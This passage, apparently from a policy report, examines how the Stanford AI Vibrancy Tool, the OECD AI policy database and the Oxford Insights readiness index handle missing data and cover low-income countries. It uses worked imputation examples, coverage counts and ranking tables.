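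The number of points a country gains from a median filled in for missing data depends on the indicator. When a few countries hold most of what an indicator counts, the median is close to the bottom of the scale and adds little. For example, the United States attracted $67.2 billion of private AI investment in 2023 and China, in second place, $7.8 billion. On a scale from 0 to 100, China would get about 12 points for investment and the median country fewer. The number of supercomputers is probably similar. Rates such as the share of LinkedIn members who work in AI vary less from country to country, so the median could be well up the scale. The five LinkedIn indicators carry about 10 percent of the total score. If the median country were halfway up the scale on all of them, a country with no LinkedIn data would receive about 5 points from the medians alone. In the 2023 ranking, only 9 points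 separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth, and the countries further down were often closer together than that.

The best argument for the 70 percent rule is that a country with real data on 15 indicators and medians for the other 27 would have a score based mostly on other countries' data. It could then rank above a country that had reported its own modest figures. Leaving such a country out is more honest, but readers see 36 bars and no sign that the missing countries were considered.

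The medians could also be too low for a poor country with a great deal of AI activity that no source records. This is unlikely for supercomputers, but less so for social media posts or code written by people who don't give their location.

### How adding poor countries would change the other scores

Adding low-income countries would lower the bottom of the scale on some indicators, whereas leaving Country A out of the invented index raised it. Adding them would also shift the medians. The table uses invented internet speeds for five countries, one of which has no data, and then adds a sixth country with a speed of 10.

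| | Speed in Mbps | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 50 | 0 | 21 |
| Country Q | 100 | 33 | 47 |
| Country R | 150 | 67 | 74 |
| Country S | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Country T | no data | 50 | 47 |
| Country U (new) | 10 | – | 0 |

P, Q and R rise because the scale now starts at 10 instead of 50. T falls because the median drops from 125 to 100. T ranked above Q before U joined, and now they are level.

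The gap between Q and R also narrows, from 33 points to 26, so internet speed separates them less relative to other indicators, and they could change places in the overall ranking. The effect would be weaker for indicators where the lowest country already has zero, such as the number of notable models, because a new country with zero doesn't move the bottom of the scale. It would be strongest for internet speed and the LinkedIn rates. Existing countries with the most missing data, such as Russia and Turkey, would be most likely to lose, since their estimated values depend on which other countries are in the group.

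A low-income country with a national AI strategy could gain up to 4.4 points out of 100 under Stanford's 2024 weights if the Vibrancy Tool covered it, about half of what a strategy was worth in the Oxford Insights index that year. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), developing countries published more than half of the new national AI strategies in 2025, but the tool doesn't count strategies from countries it leaves out.

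### What Stanford wants to change, and what it has changed

The Stanford team present the limited list as a data problem. They say they asked national statistical offices for the number of graduates and got incomplete figures from some and no answer from others. They invite governments to collaborate and researchers to suggest new indicators and sources. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), the article that launched the tool, the institute's research director, Vanessa Parli, hoped that the tool would lead to better data collection and joint work with other countries. Nestor Maslej, who managed the AI Index, said the team were adding countries "as countries build out their AI ecosystems". That means a country joins after it has an AI industry to measure, which could be a long wait for most low-income countries. If a country's missing indicators are really zeros, better statistics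 alone wouldn't be enough to add it.

The 2025 edition changed the indicators more than the countries. According to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index Stanford HAI*, the score now uses 23 indicators instead of 42, chosen because they are highly comparable. The 13-of-42 example applies only to the 2024 edition. If the 70 percent rule still holds, a country now needs data for at least 17 of the 23 indicators. That would be easier if Stanford had removed the indicators with data for few countries, and harder if it had kept those from LinkedIn and the Top500 list while cutting others.

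The new edition changed the 2023 ranks of both the United Kingdom and India. The United Kingdom ranked third for 2023 in the 2024 edition but sixth in the new one, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025). India ranked third for 2024 with 21.59 points, fewer than the 25.54 it had for 2023 in the older edition. Moving education into the new Talent pillar may have hurt the United Kingdom, which had led the world in English-language AI degrees, but that is a guess. AI Spectrum India places India's rise between 2024 and 2025, but Stanford's data end in 2024, and Outlook Business correctly places it between 2023 and 2024.

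Stanford has promised an update for the end of 2026. Its method notes should show whether the 70 percent rule still applies, which countries are exceptions, and whether a country with no supercomputer is still treated as having no data.

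## How a country enters the OECD policy database

Stanford's tool includes a country when enough data on it exist. The OECD's policy database includes a country when somebody, usually an official of that country's government, reports one of its policies. A country can therefore be missing from the OECD database because it has no AI policy or because nobody reported its policy, and the list of countries does not show which.

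### Who writes the entries

Since 2019 the OECD has collected AI policies through an online survey. Each government can appoint one or more national contact points, officials who fill in the survey and correct their country's older entries. Under the OECD's guidance, last updated in February 2023, they should report which bodies coordinate AI policy, what the government is doing to carry out the OECD's AI recommendations, and how it deals with ethical problems. For each initiative, the official picks from 25 types of policy instrument and answers follow-up questions about the budget, private funding and whether anyone has evaluated the initiative. Officials may skip questions they can't answer.

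International organisations also submit their own initiatives alongside the contact points, and OECD analysts add and edit entries. In the Policy Navigator, which replaced the older database in 2025, a new submission appears on the site immediately, and analysts and contact points check it afterwards. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, which documents a new tool for helping governments find gaps in their AI policies, contact points validate their country's entries twice a year. Submission is voluntary, and the OECD does not check whether the policies work.

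How much a government reports depends partly on who does the reporting. OECD staff told Susan Ariel Aaronson, who studied the database for a Canadian think tank in *Building Trust in AI* (2023), that a government's contact points may not have full information from all the agencies working on AI. Only some countries report everything they do.

Membership of the OECD or the European Union matters even more. In December 2024 the database included all 38 OECD members and all 27 EU members, which make up 43 countries because some belong to both. It included only 26 of the other 150 members of the United Nations, or 17 percent. No low-income country belongs to the OECD or the EU, and even among non-members, low-income countries were less likely to be included. The database covered 2 of the 25 low-income countries, compared with 24 of the other 125 non-members.

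### What the database holds

| Date | Initiatives | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 814 | 61 countries and the EU |
| February 2023 | over 800 | 69, counting the EU |
| December 2024 and March 2025 | over 1,000 | 69 countries, and the EU |
| 2025, when the Navigator opened | over 1,300 | more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations |
| 2026, in the toolkit's documentation | 2,297 | more than 80 jurisdictions |

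If the OECD's wording is exact, the database covered 68 countries and the EU in February 2023, so only one country joined in almost two years. The number of initiatives kept rising, mostly because governments already in the database added more.

The same probably happened after the Navigator opened. The total grew by about three-quarters, while the OECD still described its coverage as more than 80 jurisdictions. One likely reason is that the OECD was adding initiatives reported under the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, which *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* scheduled for the last quarter of 2025. That would have added detail on countries the Navigator already covered well.

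Nine African countries were in the database in December 2024. The African Union's separate entry did not count towards the 69 countries.

The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* gives the year in which each African country adopted a national AI strategy, as far as was known in April 2026. The following table compares that list with the December 2024 database to check how well those nine represented African policy.

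| | In the database, December 2024 | Not in the database, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy adopted by the end of 2024 | Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda, Tunisia | Algeria, Benin, Ethiopia, Ghana, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
| No strategy adopted by then | Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda | 37 other countries |

For Africa, presence in the database was a poor guide to whether a country had an AI strategy. Eight of the twelve African countries with a strategy were missing from the database. Five of the nine African countries in the database had no strategy, although they had reported other initiatives. Uganda, one of only two low-income countries included, was still drafting its strategy in 2026.

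The OECD's list of strategies also contains errors. It gives Zimbabwe two adoption dates, 2023 and 2026, and lists Lesotho both as having adopted a strategy and as still drafting one. If Zimbabwe's only strategy dates from 2026, the database missed seven of eleven strategies, which hardly changes the result.

### Five strategies in six days

Contact points added several of the missing strategies in April 2026. They added the *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* and the *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2023–2033* on 22 April, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* and Ethiopia's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* on 23 April, and Benin's *National Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Strategy 2023–2027* on 27 April. An OECD analyst updated all five entries on 28 April.

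None of these strategies was new. Ethiopia had issued its policy 22 months earlier, and Benin had adopted its strategy 39 months earlier. But contact with the OECD had increased. On 10 and 11 March 2026, the OECD, the French development agency and the British foreign ministry held a workshop in Nairobi for officials from 12 African countries, as part of the work on the toolkit. The OECD also collected missing initiatives and uploaded them before the toolkit's first release. It doesn't connect these efforts to the five entries, but five countries' old strategies are unlikely to have been added in the same week by chance.

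With these additions, the database covers at least 14 African countries, assuming the OECD has removed none. Four of the five new countries are lower-middle-income, so the database now covers at least 11 of the 47 countries in that group. The fifth, Ethiopia, is low-income. The OECD plans to add more examples to the Navigator, particularly from lower-income and non-member economies, so these counts may rise again even if no country changes its policies. A chart of AI policies by year of entry would show a surge in Africa in 2026, although most of that growth happened in 2023 and 2024.

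### How to check a blank

A country may have an AI strategy even if the OECD lists none, so a careful reader would also check at least a recent list of strategies compiled by someone else and the government's own documents. These checks gave different results for three low-income countries that were absent from the database in December 2024.

The OECD database showed no AI policy for Ethiopia until April 2026, although the country's Council of Ministers had issued one in June 2024. The policy's original title is in Amharic, so an English search of government websites could easily miss it. In its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI names Ethiopia among the African countries with new strategies.

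**Sierra Leone.** The blank correctly reflected the lack of a national AI strategy. In *Sierra Leone Takes a Purpose-Driven Approach to AI*, the country's communication ministry describes the strategy as "forthcoming". Premier Media's *Sierra Leone Advances National AI Strategy to Support Digital Expansion* (2026) reported on 26 May that work on it had just begun, with a three-day consultation and help from the World Bank. However, the ministry and the World Bank had already assessed the country's readiness for AI. The OECD accepts projects in which a government takes part alongside others, so this assessment could probably have gone into the database.

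Chad's blank entry was probably correct, but the evidence for it is weaker. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, a review by the technology news site Tech Labari, lists Chad among about 34 African countries that had released no AI policy by October 2025. Chad is also missing from the OECD's April 2026 list of strategies. Both lists are secondary sources and can be wrong. For example, Tech Labari lists Zimbabwe as still drafting in October 2025, two years after the first adoption date the OECD gives for it. Without a statement from Chad's government, the evidence shows only that two reviews, dated October 2025 and April 2026, found no strategy.

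Blanks for low-income countries now seem to result more from a lack of strategies than from under-reporting. Of the 21 low-income countries in Africa, only Rwanda and Ethiopia are on the OECD's list of countries that have adopted a strategy, and both are now in the database. Under-reporting has been a bigger problem among lower-middle-income countries such as Ghana and Senegal. More low-income countries could soon have strategies, since Uganda is drafting one and Sierra Leone has started work on one.

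The AI Index is less helpful than it may seem for counting strategies by income. Its policy chapter describes "particular momentum among lower-income economies", and reports that emerging economies produced more than half of the strategies newly adopted in 2024. (The chapter dates that share to 2024, not 2025.) It doesn't break the strategies down by World Bank income group, and "emerging economies" is a much wider category than low-income countries. The chapter names seven countries as examples of the new strategies. In the July 2026 classification they fall into these groups:

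| Income group | Countries named by the AI Index |
|---|---|
| Low | Ethiopia |
| Lower-middle | Ghana, Nepal, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle | Jamaica, Sri Lanka |
| High | Costa Rica |

The seven examples are not a full count, so they do not support a claim such as "poor countries now publish most new AI strategies". The chapter takes its data partly from Oxford Insights, so it is not fully independent of that firm's index. Stanford also warns that the data cover what governments have published, and so indicate intentions rather than progress.

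### Why the number of initiatives is a poor measure

Once a country is in the database, its page lists its initiatives, but their number is not a reliable measure of how strong the country's AI policy is. OECD's *AI initiatives from Ethiopia* lists one and OECD's *AI initiatives from Ghana* lists two, while the average per jurisdiction is now 28. That average was about 16 when the Navigator opened, and the increase does not mean that the world's AI policy became almost twice as strong in the months that followed.

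The initiatives are also too different to be added together. The OECD's *AI initiatives from Rwanda* lists five: a national AI policy, a data protection law, a planned centre of excellence in digitalisation and AI, a technology centre set up with the World Economic Forum, and the African campus of Carnegie Mellon University. Rwanda therefore has five times as many entries as Ethiopia, although each country has one national policy on AI. The OECD's rules allow a general law into the database if it mentions AI or a related field such as automated decisions, so one country's contact point may list a data protection law that another country's leaves out.

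The Navigator has an entry for itself, OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), which uses the Navigator's earlier name. The entry lists 2019 as the start year, "Active" as the status, and "To be determined" as the overview.

Aaronson's study is the most thorough check of what lies behind the numbers. With a research assistant, Aaronson went through all 814 initiatives that were on the site in August 2022 and compared them with national sources. Four were duplicates and about 30 were blank, which left 780. Governments reported that 48 of these had been evaluated. Aaronson looked for the 48 evaluations and found four:

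| What Aaronson found | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| An evaluation | 4 |
| An evaluation with no stated method, counted as in progress | 3 |
| No link to any evaluation | 27 |
| A report on the programme instead of an evaluation | 8 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government site without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document that could not be translated | 1 |

About one initiative in 200 had an evaluation that an outsider could read. Aaronson judged all four evaluations useful and credible, but none was completely independent of the government concerned. Some entries were out of date, and some activities that governments reported, such as public consultations, did not appear on national websites.

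When the OECD saw an early version of the paper, it replied that governments had launched most of the initiatives in 2019 and 2020, so it might be too soon to evaluate them. This is a reasonable defence of the newer programmes, but Aaronson answered that some of the others had begun decades earlier. Even so, the count is not a good measure of strength, because there is not yet evidence that a programme too young to evaluate has any effect. The study's data also include no low-income countries, so the results describe mainly richer ones.

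Even a careful entry can quickly go out of date. Ghana's contact point entered the country's 2023 to 2033 strategy on 22 April 2026. Ghana launched a new strategy two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President of Ghana launched National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2035*, but its page still lists the old one. The entry also answers "yes" when asked if a monitoring mechanism exists, and names a Responsible AI Office that will review progress every quarter. But the old strategy only recommends creating that office, so the "yes" refers to a planned mechanism.

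To compare two governments' policies, it is better to check whether each has adopted a strategy, whether it has an AI law in force, how much money it has committed, and whether anyone has published an evaluation. For a country with one or two entries, this takes less than an hour, and the answers can come from the original documents.

### What the Igarapé Institute counted

Studies that use the OECD's data have the same gaps. *Governance Gaps* (2025), a study of safe and trustworthy AI by the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, uses that data to count 734 AI policy instruments issued between 2011 and 2024 by 78 countries and regional organisations. The count includes guidelines from companies, universities and charities as well as government policies.

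The United States has 131 of the 734 instruments, compared with 183 for the whole of the "Global South", which the study defines as Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. Sub-Saharan Africa has 15, or 2 percent. Only 24 of the 734 are laws or binding agreements, and most of those were still proposals. The South's share of new instruments rose from 20 percent in 2017 to 38 percent in 2024. The study reports 300 percent growth for Sub-Saharan Africa, from 3 instruments in 2015–2019 to 12 in 2020–2024.

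The table of income groups gives low-income countries 105 instruments and upper-middle-income countries 3. The two labels must have been swapped, because China is upper-middle-income and has 27 instruments on its own. With the labels corrected, low-income countries have 3 of the 734 instruments, or 0.4 percent instead of 14 percent. Rwanda has three according to the same study, so it would account for the entire low-income total.

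About half of the institute's entries come from the OECD database; the share is 58 percent for the South and 48 percent for the North. The institute tried to compensate with its own web searches, which supplied 19 percent of the South's entries. But it downloaded the OECD data in January 2025, before the database included the strategies of Benin, Ethiopia, Ghana, Senegal and Zambia. The institute suggests that outdated databases may explain why the number of new instruments fell from 98 in 2023 to 77 in 2024.

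Relying on the OECD also affects a finding about who makes policy. Governments issued 92 percent of the South's instruments and 63 percent of the North's, and the institute asks whether other voices in the South go unheard. Perhaps they do, but the OECD's database leaves out rules written only by companies or charities, and it supplied a larger share of the South's entries than of the North's. The institute acknowledges this bias in a note and argues that the regional contrast is still clear. The gap is 29 points, so the institute is probably right about its direction, but its size is uncertain.

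### The site's live data and the OECD.AI Index

The OECD.AI website also publishes charts of AI activity by country, which do not depend on contact points. The Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia built the charts. The OECD lists sources including OpenAlex and Scopus for research papers, Preqin for investment, LinkedIn and Adzuna for jobs, GitHub for software and Hugging Face for AI models. A country can appear in the research data without any policy entry once its universities publish papers on AI, or be missing from the jobs data despite having many policies listed.

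Countries therefore have to be counted separately for each chart. Stanford also uses several of the sources, including LinkedIn, GitHub and the course directory Studyportals, so some of the same gaps will recur. The OECD warns that results may differ from those in its own research because the sources and methods sometimes differ.

The OECD.AI Index of February 2026 combines 28 indicators, some from the Observatory and some new. The OECD groups them under the five things that its AI recommendation asks of governments:

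- investing in AI research and development
- fostering an inclusive environment for AI, including the infrastructure it needs
- shaping rules and policies that enable AI and work across borders
- building skills and preparing for changes in the labour market
- cooperating internationally on trustworthy AI

The index covers the 38 OECD members, of which 35 are high-income and three (Colombia, Mexico and Turkey) are upper-middle-income. It therefore includes none of the 72 low-income and lower-middle-income economies, whereas Stanford's tool includes India, which is lower-middle-income. Low-income countries are left out because they are not OECD members, whatever their AI policies.

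Some data are missing even for these countries. The foreword to the OECD's technical paper lists imputing missing values as a step in building the index, along with scaling and weighting, but doesn't name the method. Because most of these countries are rich, an estimate based on the other members would at least draw on similar economies.

Neither the foreword nor the OECD's launch page mentions a plan to extend the index to non-members. The OECD's announced plans for lower-income economies concern the policy database, where a government can add its own entry even if its country's statistics are incomplete.

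## How much of an Oxford Insights score is measured

In its 2022 and 2024 editions, Oxford Insights ranked a country only if it had data on about half of the indicators, so up to half of a published score could be an estimate. The 2025 edition ranks 195 countries and states no such rule. It covers all 25 low-income countries and all 47 lower-middle-income ones, far more than Stanford's tool or the OECD's database. But the report doesn't show how much of the score for a country such as Chad or Eritrea is based on data about that country.

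### The rules up to 2024

Oxford Insights explains its method in an annex to *Government AI Readiness 2022* (Rogerson, Hankins and colleagues, 2023). That index ranked only countries with measured values for at least 20 of its 39 indicators, which excluded 13 countries. Only North Korea and Somalia were low-income, and most of the others were very small states such as Liechtenstein and Tuvalu. For a ranked country, the firm could have estimated up to 19 values. Some indicators count for more than others. If the firm averaged them in 2022 as it did in 2024, those 19 could have supplied about 52 percent of the total.

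For most indicators, Oxford Insights replaced a missing value with the average of the country's peer group, meaning countries in the same region and World Bank income group. A few indicators could only be 0, 50 or 100, so the firm rounded the average to the nearest of these. An average of 30 became 50, and an average of 20 became 0.

Oxford Insights didn't estimate missing data for Afghanistan, the Maldives, Seychelles, Syria and Yemen, because each was alone in its peer group or every country in the group lacked the same data. The firm doesn't say whether it counted the missing values as zeros or left them out of the average, which can make a large difference.

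The 2022 method treated poor countries better than Stanford's does in one respect. For nearly every indicator, the scale started at 0 rather than at the lowest country's value, so adding a very poor country didn't raise the other countries' scores.

Oxford Insights acknowledges the limits in the annex and regional chapters. The number of ranked Pacific countries rose from three to eight in 2022, but many had only just passed the test, and the firm warned that their scores were "still fairly reliant on imputed data".

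UCLA's *Data Critique*, a web page about the 2024 data, describes much the same rules for that year's 40 indicators. Seven countries were excluded because they had data on fewer than half of the indicators: North Korea, Dominica, Micronesia, Monaco, Nauru, Palau and Tuvalu. The list of countries without a usable peer group grew to 11. It still included Afghanistan, Syria and Yemen, and now also included the United States and Canada, the only two countries in their region.

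The number of countries in the index rose from 181 in 2022 to 193 in 2023, according to ICTworks' *Ranking African Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness* (2024), then fell to 188 in 2024, according to the Tashkent Times. The figure of 193 that some sources give for the 2024 edition is the previous year's total.

### The seven countries that came back

All seven countries that dropped out in 2024 are in the 2025 ranking. Adding them to the previous 188 gives 195, the 193 United Nations members plus Taiwan and the State of Palestine.

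The report by Iida and colleagues has no methodology annex, and it doesn't give a minimum amount of data or explain how the firm fills gaps. Either the firm found enough data on all seven countries within a year, or it relaxed the rule. The new indicators may have made data easier to find, since a researcher who finds no AI strategy for Tuvalu can enter a zero and count it as measured data.

Some of the results are hard to explain that way. The table sets the seven beside Kenya and Rwanda on two of the pillars.

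| | Income group, July 2026 | Rank | AI infrastructure | Development and diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco | High | 105 | 48.02 | 34.95 |
| Palau | High | 151 | 41.48 | 20.00 |
| Nauru | High | 160 | 41.71 | 21.00 |
| North Korea | Low | 167 | 31.74 | 33.77 |
| Tuvalu | Upper-middle | 169 | 39.47 | 25.00 |
| Micronesia | Upper-middle | 172 | 28.66 | 22.16 |
| Dominica | Upper-middle | 174 | 34.50 | 12.89 |
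| *Kenya* | Lower-middle | 68 | 39.17 | 35.48 |
| *Rwanda* | Low | 74 | 33.92 | 29.36 |

Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, scores slightly higher than Kenya on AI infrastructure. North Korea scores higher than Rwanda and Croatia (29.92) on a pillar meant to measure the maturity of a country's AI sector. Broad indicators, such as internet access per head, or estimates based on richer neighbours could explain the Pacific scores. The firm offers the full data set for download, so readers can check a score before relying on it.

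### Covered by the index but missing from its sources

Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa*, checked how many of the African Union's 55 members the 2022 edition covered, counting a country as covered if it had at least one indicator. The index covered 52, all but Somalia, Equatorial Guinea and the Sahrawi Republic. Stanford's AI Index report for 2023 covered 16.

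The figure of 52 gives little information about the underlying data. The open-data indicator, which estimates how much public data is available to train AI models, comes from the Global Data Barometer. That survey covers 109 countries, only 23 of them in the African Union. According to Diallo and colleagues, every country outside the survey got a zero, when "not available" would have been accurate.

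This doesn't fit easily with the firm's own account, in which a gap normally gets the peer average. But the annex says the firm used peer averages for most indicators with missing data, not all, so open data may have been an exception. Open data was one of five indicators in one of the three dimensions of one of the three pillars, so it was worth at most 2.2 points out of 100. Even that could affect rankings near the bottom of the table, where eight Sub-Saharan countries, from Malawi to the Republic of the Congo, scored between 24.46 and 26.20.

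The engineering education indicator has a similar problem. It uses the QS ranking of 1,500 universities, which includes African universities only from South Africa and Egypt. Half of one part of the QS ranking depends on surveys of academics. A rival ranking that relies mainly on metrics included universities from five African countries in its top 1,000. So a country's score for the quality of its universities depends partly on which ranking the index uses.

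Diallo and colleagues also compared scores with what governments had done. Mauritius was the highest-ranked African country in 2022, at 57th, and scored 60.34 on the data and infrastructure pillar. The team read its data policies and found weak regulation that the pillar score did not reflect. Part of this criticism is misplaced, because that pillar mostly measured connectivity and data availability. The index recorded data protection law in the government pillar, but its indicator came from a UN list of countries' legislation, which is poor evidence of whether a law works.

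Kenya had the opposite problem. It scored only 40.36 on the government pillar, but Diallo and colleagues found that its government had put a lot of money and political effort into making AI easier to use. Kenya's overall score in 2022 was 13 points below that of Mauritius. In the 2025 edition Kenya ranks 68th and Mauritius 67th, about 0.2 points apart. The index may now reflect what the team saw, or the change may come from the new method or from the AI strategy that Kenya published in 2025.

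### One country scored three ways

The effect of a missing value depends on what replaces it. The made-up index below has seven countries and five equally weighted indicators, already scaled from 0 to 100. Countries X, Y and Z are high-income. K, L, M and N are low-income neighbours, and nobody has collected data on open data or digital skills in M.

| | Online services | Internet access | Public institutions | Open data | Digital skills | Total |
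|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 95 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Y | 80 | 85 | 75 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Z | 60 | 75 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| K | 45 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 37 |
| L | 35 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 30 | 31 |
| N | 25 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| M | 50 | 40 | 60 | – | – | ? |

M's three measured values add up to 150. Its total depends on the two that are missing.

| What fills M's gaps | Open data | Digital skills | M's total | M's rank |
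|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 30 | 6th |
| Average of its peers (K, L and N) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 4th |
| Median of the rich countries (X, Y and Z) | 70 | 80 | 60 | 3rd |

If the gaps are filled with zeros, M scores 30 and ranks below K and L, although it scores higher than L on every measured indicator. If they are filled with the rich countries' median, which is close to what Stanford's rule would give a poor country, M passes Z because of data from X and Y. Ignoring the gaps and averaging M's three real values gives 50. When Oxford Insights "made no estimates" for Afghanistan, Syria and Yemen, it could have done something like filling the gaps with zeros or something like averaging the real values.

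The peer average looks the most reasonable, but it pulls M towards its income group. On the three measured indicators, M averages 50 and its peers average 35, so M leads by 15 points. On the two estimated indicators M has no lead at all, because its values are the peers' own average. Over all five, its lead shrinks to 9 points (40 against 31), which is three-fifths of 15. In general:

lead in the total = share of the index that is measured × lead on the measured indicators

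If a country has real data for only half of the index, its score shows only half of its lead over its neighbours. If it is doing worse than they are, the estimates hide half of its shortfall. If M had scored 60 on open data and 50 on digital skills, its true total would be 52, and using the peer average would have lowered its score by 12 points.

If an index fills in poor countries' missing data with the averages of other poor countries, comparisons between income groups become partly circular. The poor countries will look more alike than they are, and any strong link a study finds between income and readiness will partly reflect how the index filled in the data.

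A country's score can also change when its income group does. The World Bank moved Togo up a group in July 2026. If the next edition fills Togo's missing data with peer averages, those averages will come from a richer group of countries, and Togo's score will probably rise even if nothing in its government has changed.

### Leaving a country out or estimating its score

The argument for leaving a country out is that its rank should reflect its own data. If half of the data come from its neighbours, the rank is half about them, and a score printed to two decimal places hides this. Missing data can misplace even a large and well-studied country. The firm's *Government AI Readiness Index* (2019) ranked China 20th, although China's central and local governments were already using AI in public services, and attributed the low position largely to missing data.

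The best reply is that leaving a country out also misleads, because the country disappears from every regional average and every count of countries that are behind, and few readers notice. The cutoff is arbitrary too, since a country with 20 of 39 indicators gets a rank and one with 19 does not. Oxford Insights' old rule barely reduced low-income coverage, excluding only North Korea in 2024, while Stanford's stricter rule excludes all low-income countries.

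The case for estimating missing values is that 20 real values are worth publishing, and that an average of similar countries is usually a better guess than zero. A low-income country with no figures for AI research is probably more like its neighbours than like Switzerland or a country with no universities.

But people use the index to see whether a country is doing better or worse than others like it, and using the peer average means assuming that it is doing about the same. Diallo and colleagues make a similar complaint, arguing that gaps in the sources carry over into the final scores and hide what African governments have achieved. A government that begins to publish open data gains nothing in the ranking until the survey behind the indicator covers its country, but its estimated score could rise at once if its neighbours improve.

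Both replies are strong, and the dispute is mostly about publishing a single number. An index could publish Country M's score of 40 along with the share of it that is measured, 60 percent, and the range in which the true total lies. That range is 30 to 70, the totals M would get if both missing values were 0 or both were 100, and M could rank anywhere from third to sixth within it. An index could also include a country's data without ranking it, as WITSA does with 23 economies. The 2025 report does neither, so a gap of a few points between two low-income countries in its table is best treated as a tie.

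The evidence that Oxford Insights invited governments to send in August 2026 should fill some gaps, but it will help most where officials have time to prepare it, as with the OECD's contact points.

### How low-income countries score in 2025

The ranking table gives six pillar scores for each country but no totals. Weights of 10, 25, 15, 15, 25 and 10 percent, in the order below, reproduce the totals that Iida and colleagues give for the United States (88.36), Canada (74.66) and Fiji (37.26), so the weights are almost certainly right. The averages are simple averages over the World Bank's July 2026 groups.

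| Pillar (weight) | Low-income, 25 countries | Lower-middle-income, 47 countries | Rwanda | Ethiopia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity (10%) | 12.5 | 31.0 | 73.0 | 49.5 | 12.0 |
| AI infrastructure (25%) | 25.8 | 35.9 | 33.9 | 28.5 | 33.9 |
| Governance (15%) | 28.1 | 44.1 | 78.8 | 54.9 | 45.8 |
| Public sector adoption (15%) | 21.2 | 36.7 | 53.6 | 44.7 | 70.8 |
| Development and diffusion (25%) | 16.4 | 24.5 | 29.4 | 38.7 | 20.9 |
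| Resilience (10%) | 26.1 | 35.5 | 55.6 | 49.1 | 33.7 |
| **Total** | **21.8** | **33.9** | **48.5** | **41.6** | **35.8** |
| **Rank** | | | 74 | 91 | 113 |

Low-income countries score lowest on policy capacity, which covers a government's AI strategy, its funding and the government's part in international cooperation. They are also furthest behind the lower-middle-income group on this measure. Nine of the 25 score exactly zero: Afghanistan, Chad, Eritrea, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. For Chad, this agrees with the two reviews that found no AI policy there. But researchers can overlook a policy. Diallo and colleagues point out that Stanford's 2021 AI Index listed Kenya and Tunisia as the only African countries that had announced AI strategies, although Mauritius and Egypt had already published theirs.

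A poor government that publishes a good strategy will climb less in the 2025 index than it would have in 2024. A strategy alone was worth up to 8.3 points in 2024, while the whole policy pillar is worth only 10 in 2025. Infrastructure and the AI sector, which are expensive to build, make up half of the 2025 total.

Most of the 25 low-income countries are near the bottom of the ranking. Madagascar, the median country in the group, is 168th, and eight of the last ten countries are low-income. The other two are Haiti and Equatorial Guinea, so a low rank does not show that a country is low-income.

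Three low-income countries, Rwanda, Ethiopia and Uganda, have higher totals than the average lower-middle-income country, but none of them beats the lower-middle-income average on infrastructure. The next low-income country, Burkina Faso, ranks 127th with about 29.5 points, below the lower-middle-income average total.

Rwanda ranks above two high-income countries, Costa Rica and Kuwait. Its governance score of 78.75 is slightly higher than Singapore's and Canada's. In 2025 it hosted a continental AI summit and signed an agreement with the Gates Foundation to set up a centre for scaling up AI projects.

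Ethiopia scores highest among low-income countries for development and diffusion, and higher than Kenya. Iida and colleagues report that Ethiopia's government set aside 1.13 billion birr, about $7.7 million, for AI, and that its national AI institute is working on agriculture, health care and justice.

Uganda owes its place to one pillar, public sector adoption, where it scores 70.84 to the United Kingdom's 68.93. Its policy capacity score is slightly below the low-income average. The adoption pillar also rewards good online services, so Uganda's higher score is not evidence that its ministries use more AI than British ones.

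Only Rwanda's result has outside support. In a World Bank comparison based on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, seven low- and lower-middle-income countries scored higher than the structure of their economies would predict, and Rwanda was the only low-income country among them. This agreement carries some weight because AI indices often disagree. *Are We Ready for AI*, a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, compared seven indices and found average correlations of only 33 to 47 percent.

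If Oxford Insights still fills gaps with peer averages, all three countries' real leads could be larger than the table shows. Other low-income countries could also be doing unusually well in ways their estimated scores don't reflect.

### Why 2025 scores do not compare with earlier ones

The 2025 edition covers AI in the wider economy and the management of AI's harms, as well as public services. Oxford Insights also rebuilt the framework, gave the new pillars unequal weights and ranked seven more countries. Any of these changes could move a country's score even if nothing in the country changed.

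Sub-Saharan Africa averaged 29.38 in 2022 and 29.12 in 2025. The two averages measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence and doesn't show that the region made no progress. Over the same period, Ethiopia rose from 25.30 to 41.58, and from 31st in the region to ninth. It issued an AI policy and funded AI work in those years, so some of the rise is probably real, but the totals alone don't show how much.

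Comparisons over time are safer with a single indicator whose source and definition have stayed the same, such as whether a country has a national AI strategy. The 2026 edition may not make them easier either, since Iida and colleagues say they will refine their approach that year.

### Which version of the 2025 index to cite

According to a footnote to the ranking table in the January 2026 report, the December 2025 version contained incorrect scores and rankings. News stories and other summaries that used the December version are still online. The December figures below come from Cruz, Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* and, for the last three countries, the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais, whose figures appear to be from the December version.

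| | December 2025 rank | January 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 8 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 |
| Kazakhstan | 60 | 58 |
| Lebanon | 113 | 117 |
| Djibouti | 153 | 148 |
| Syria | 163 | 165 |

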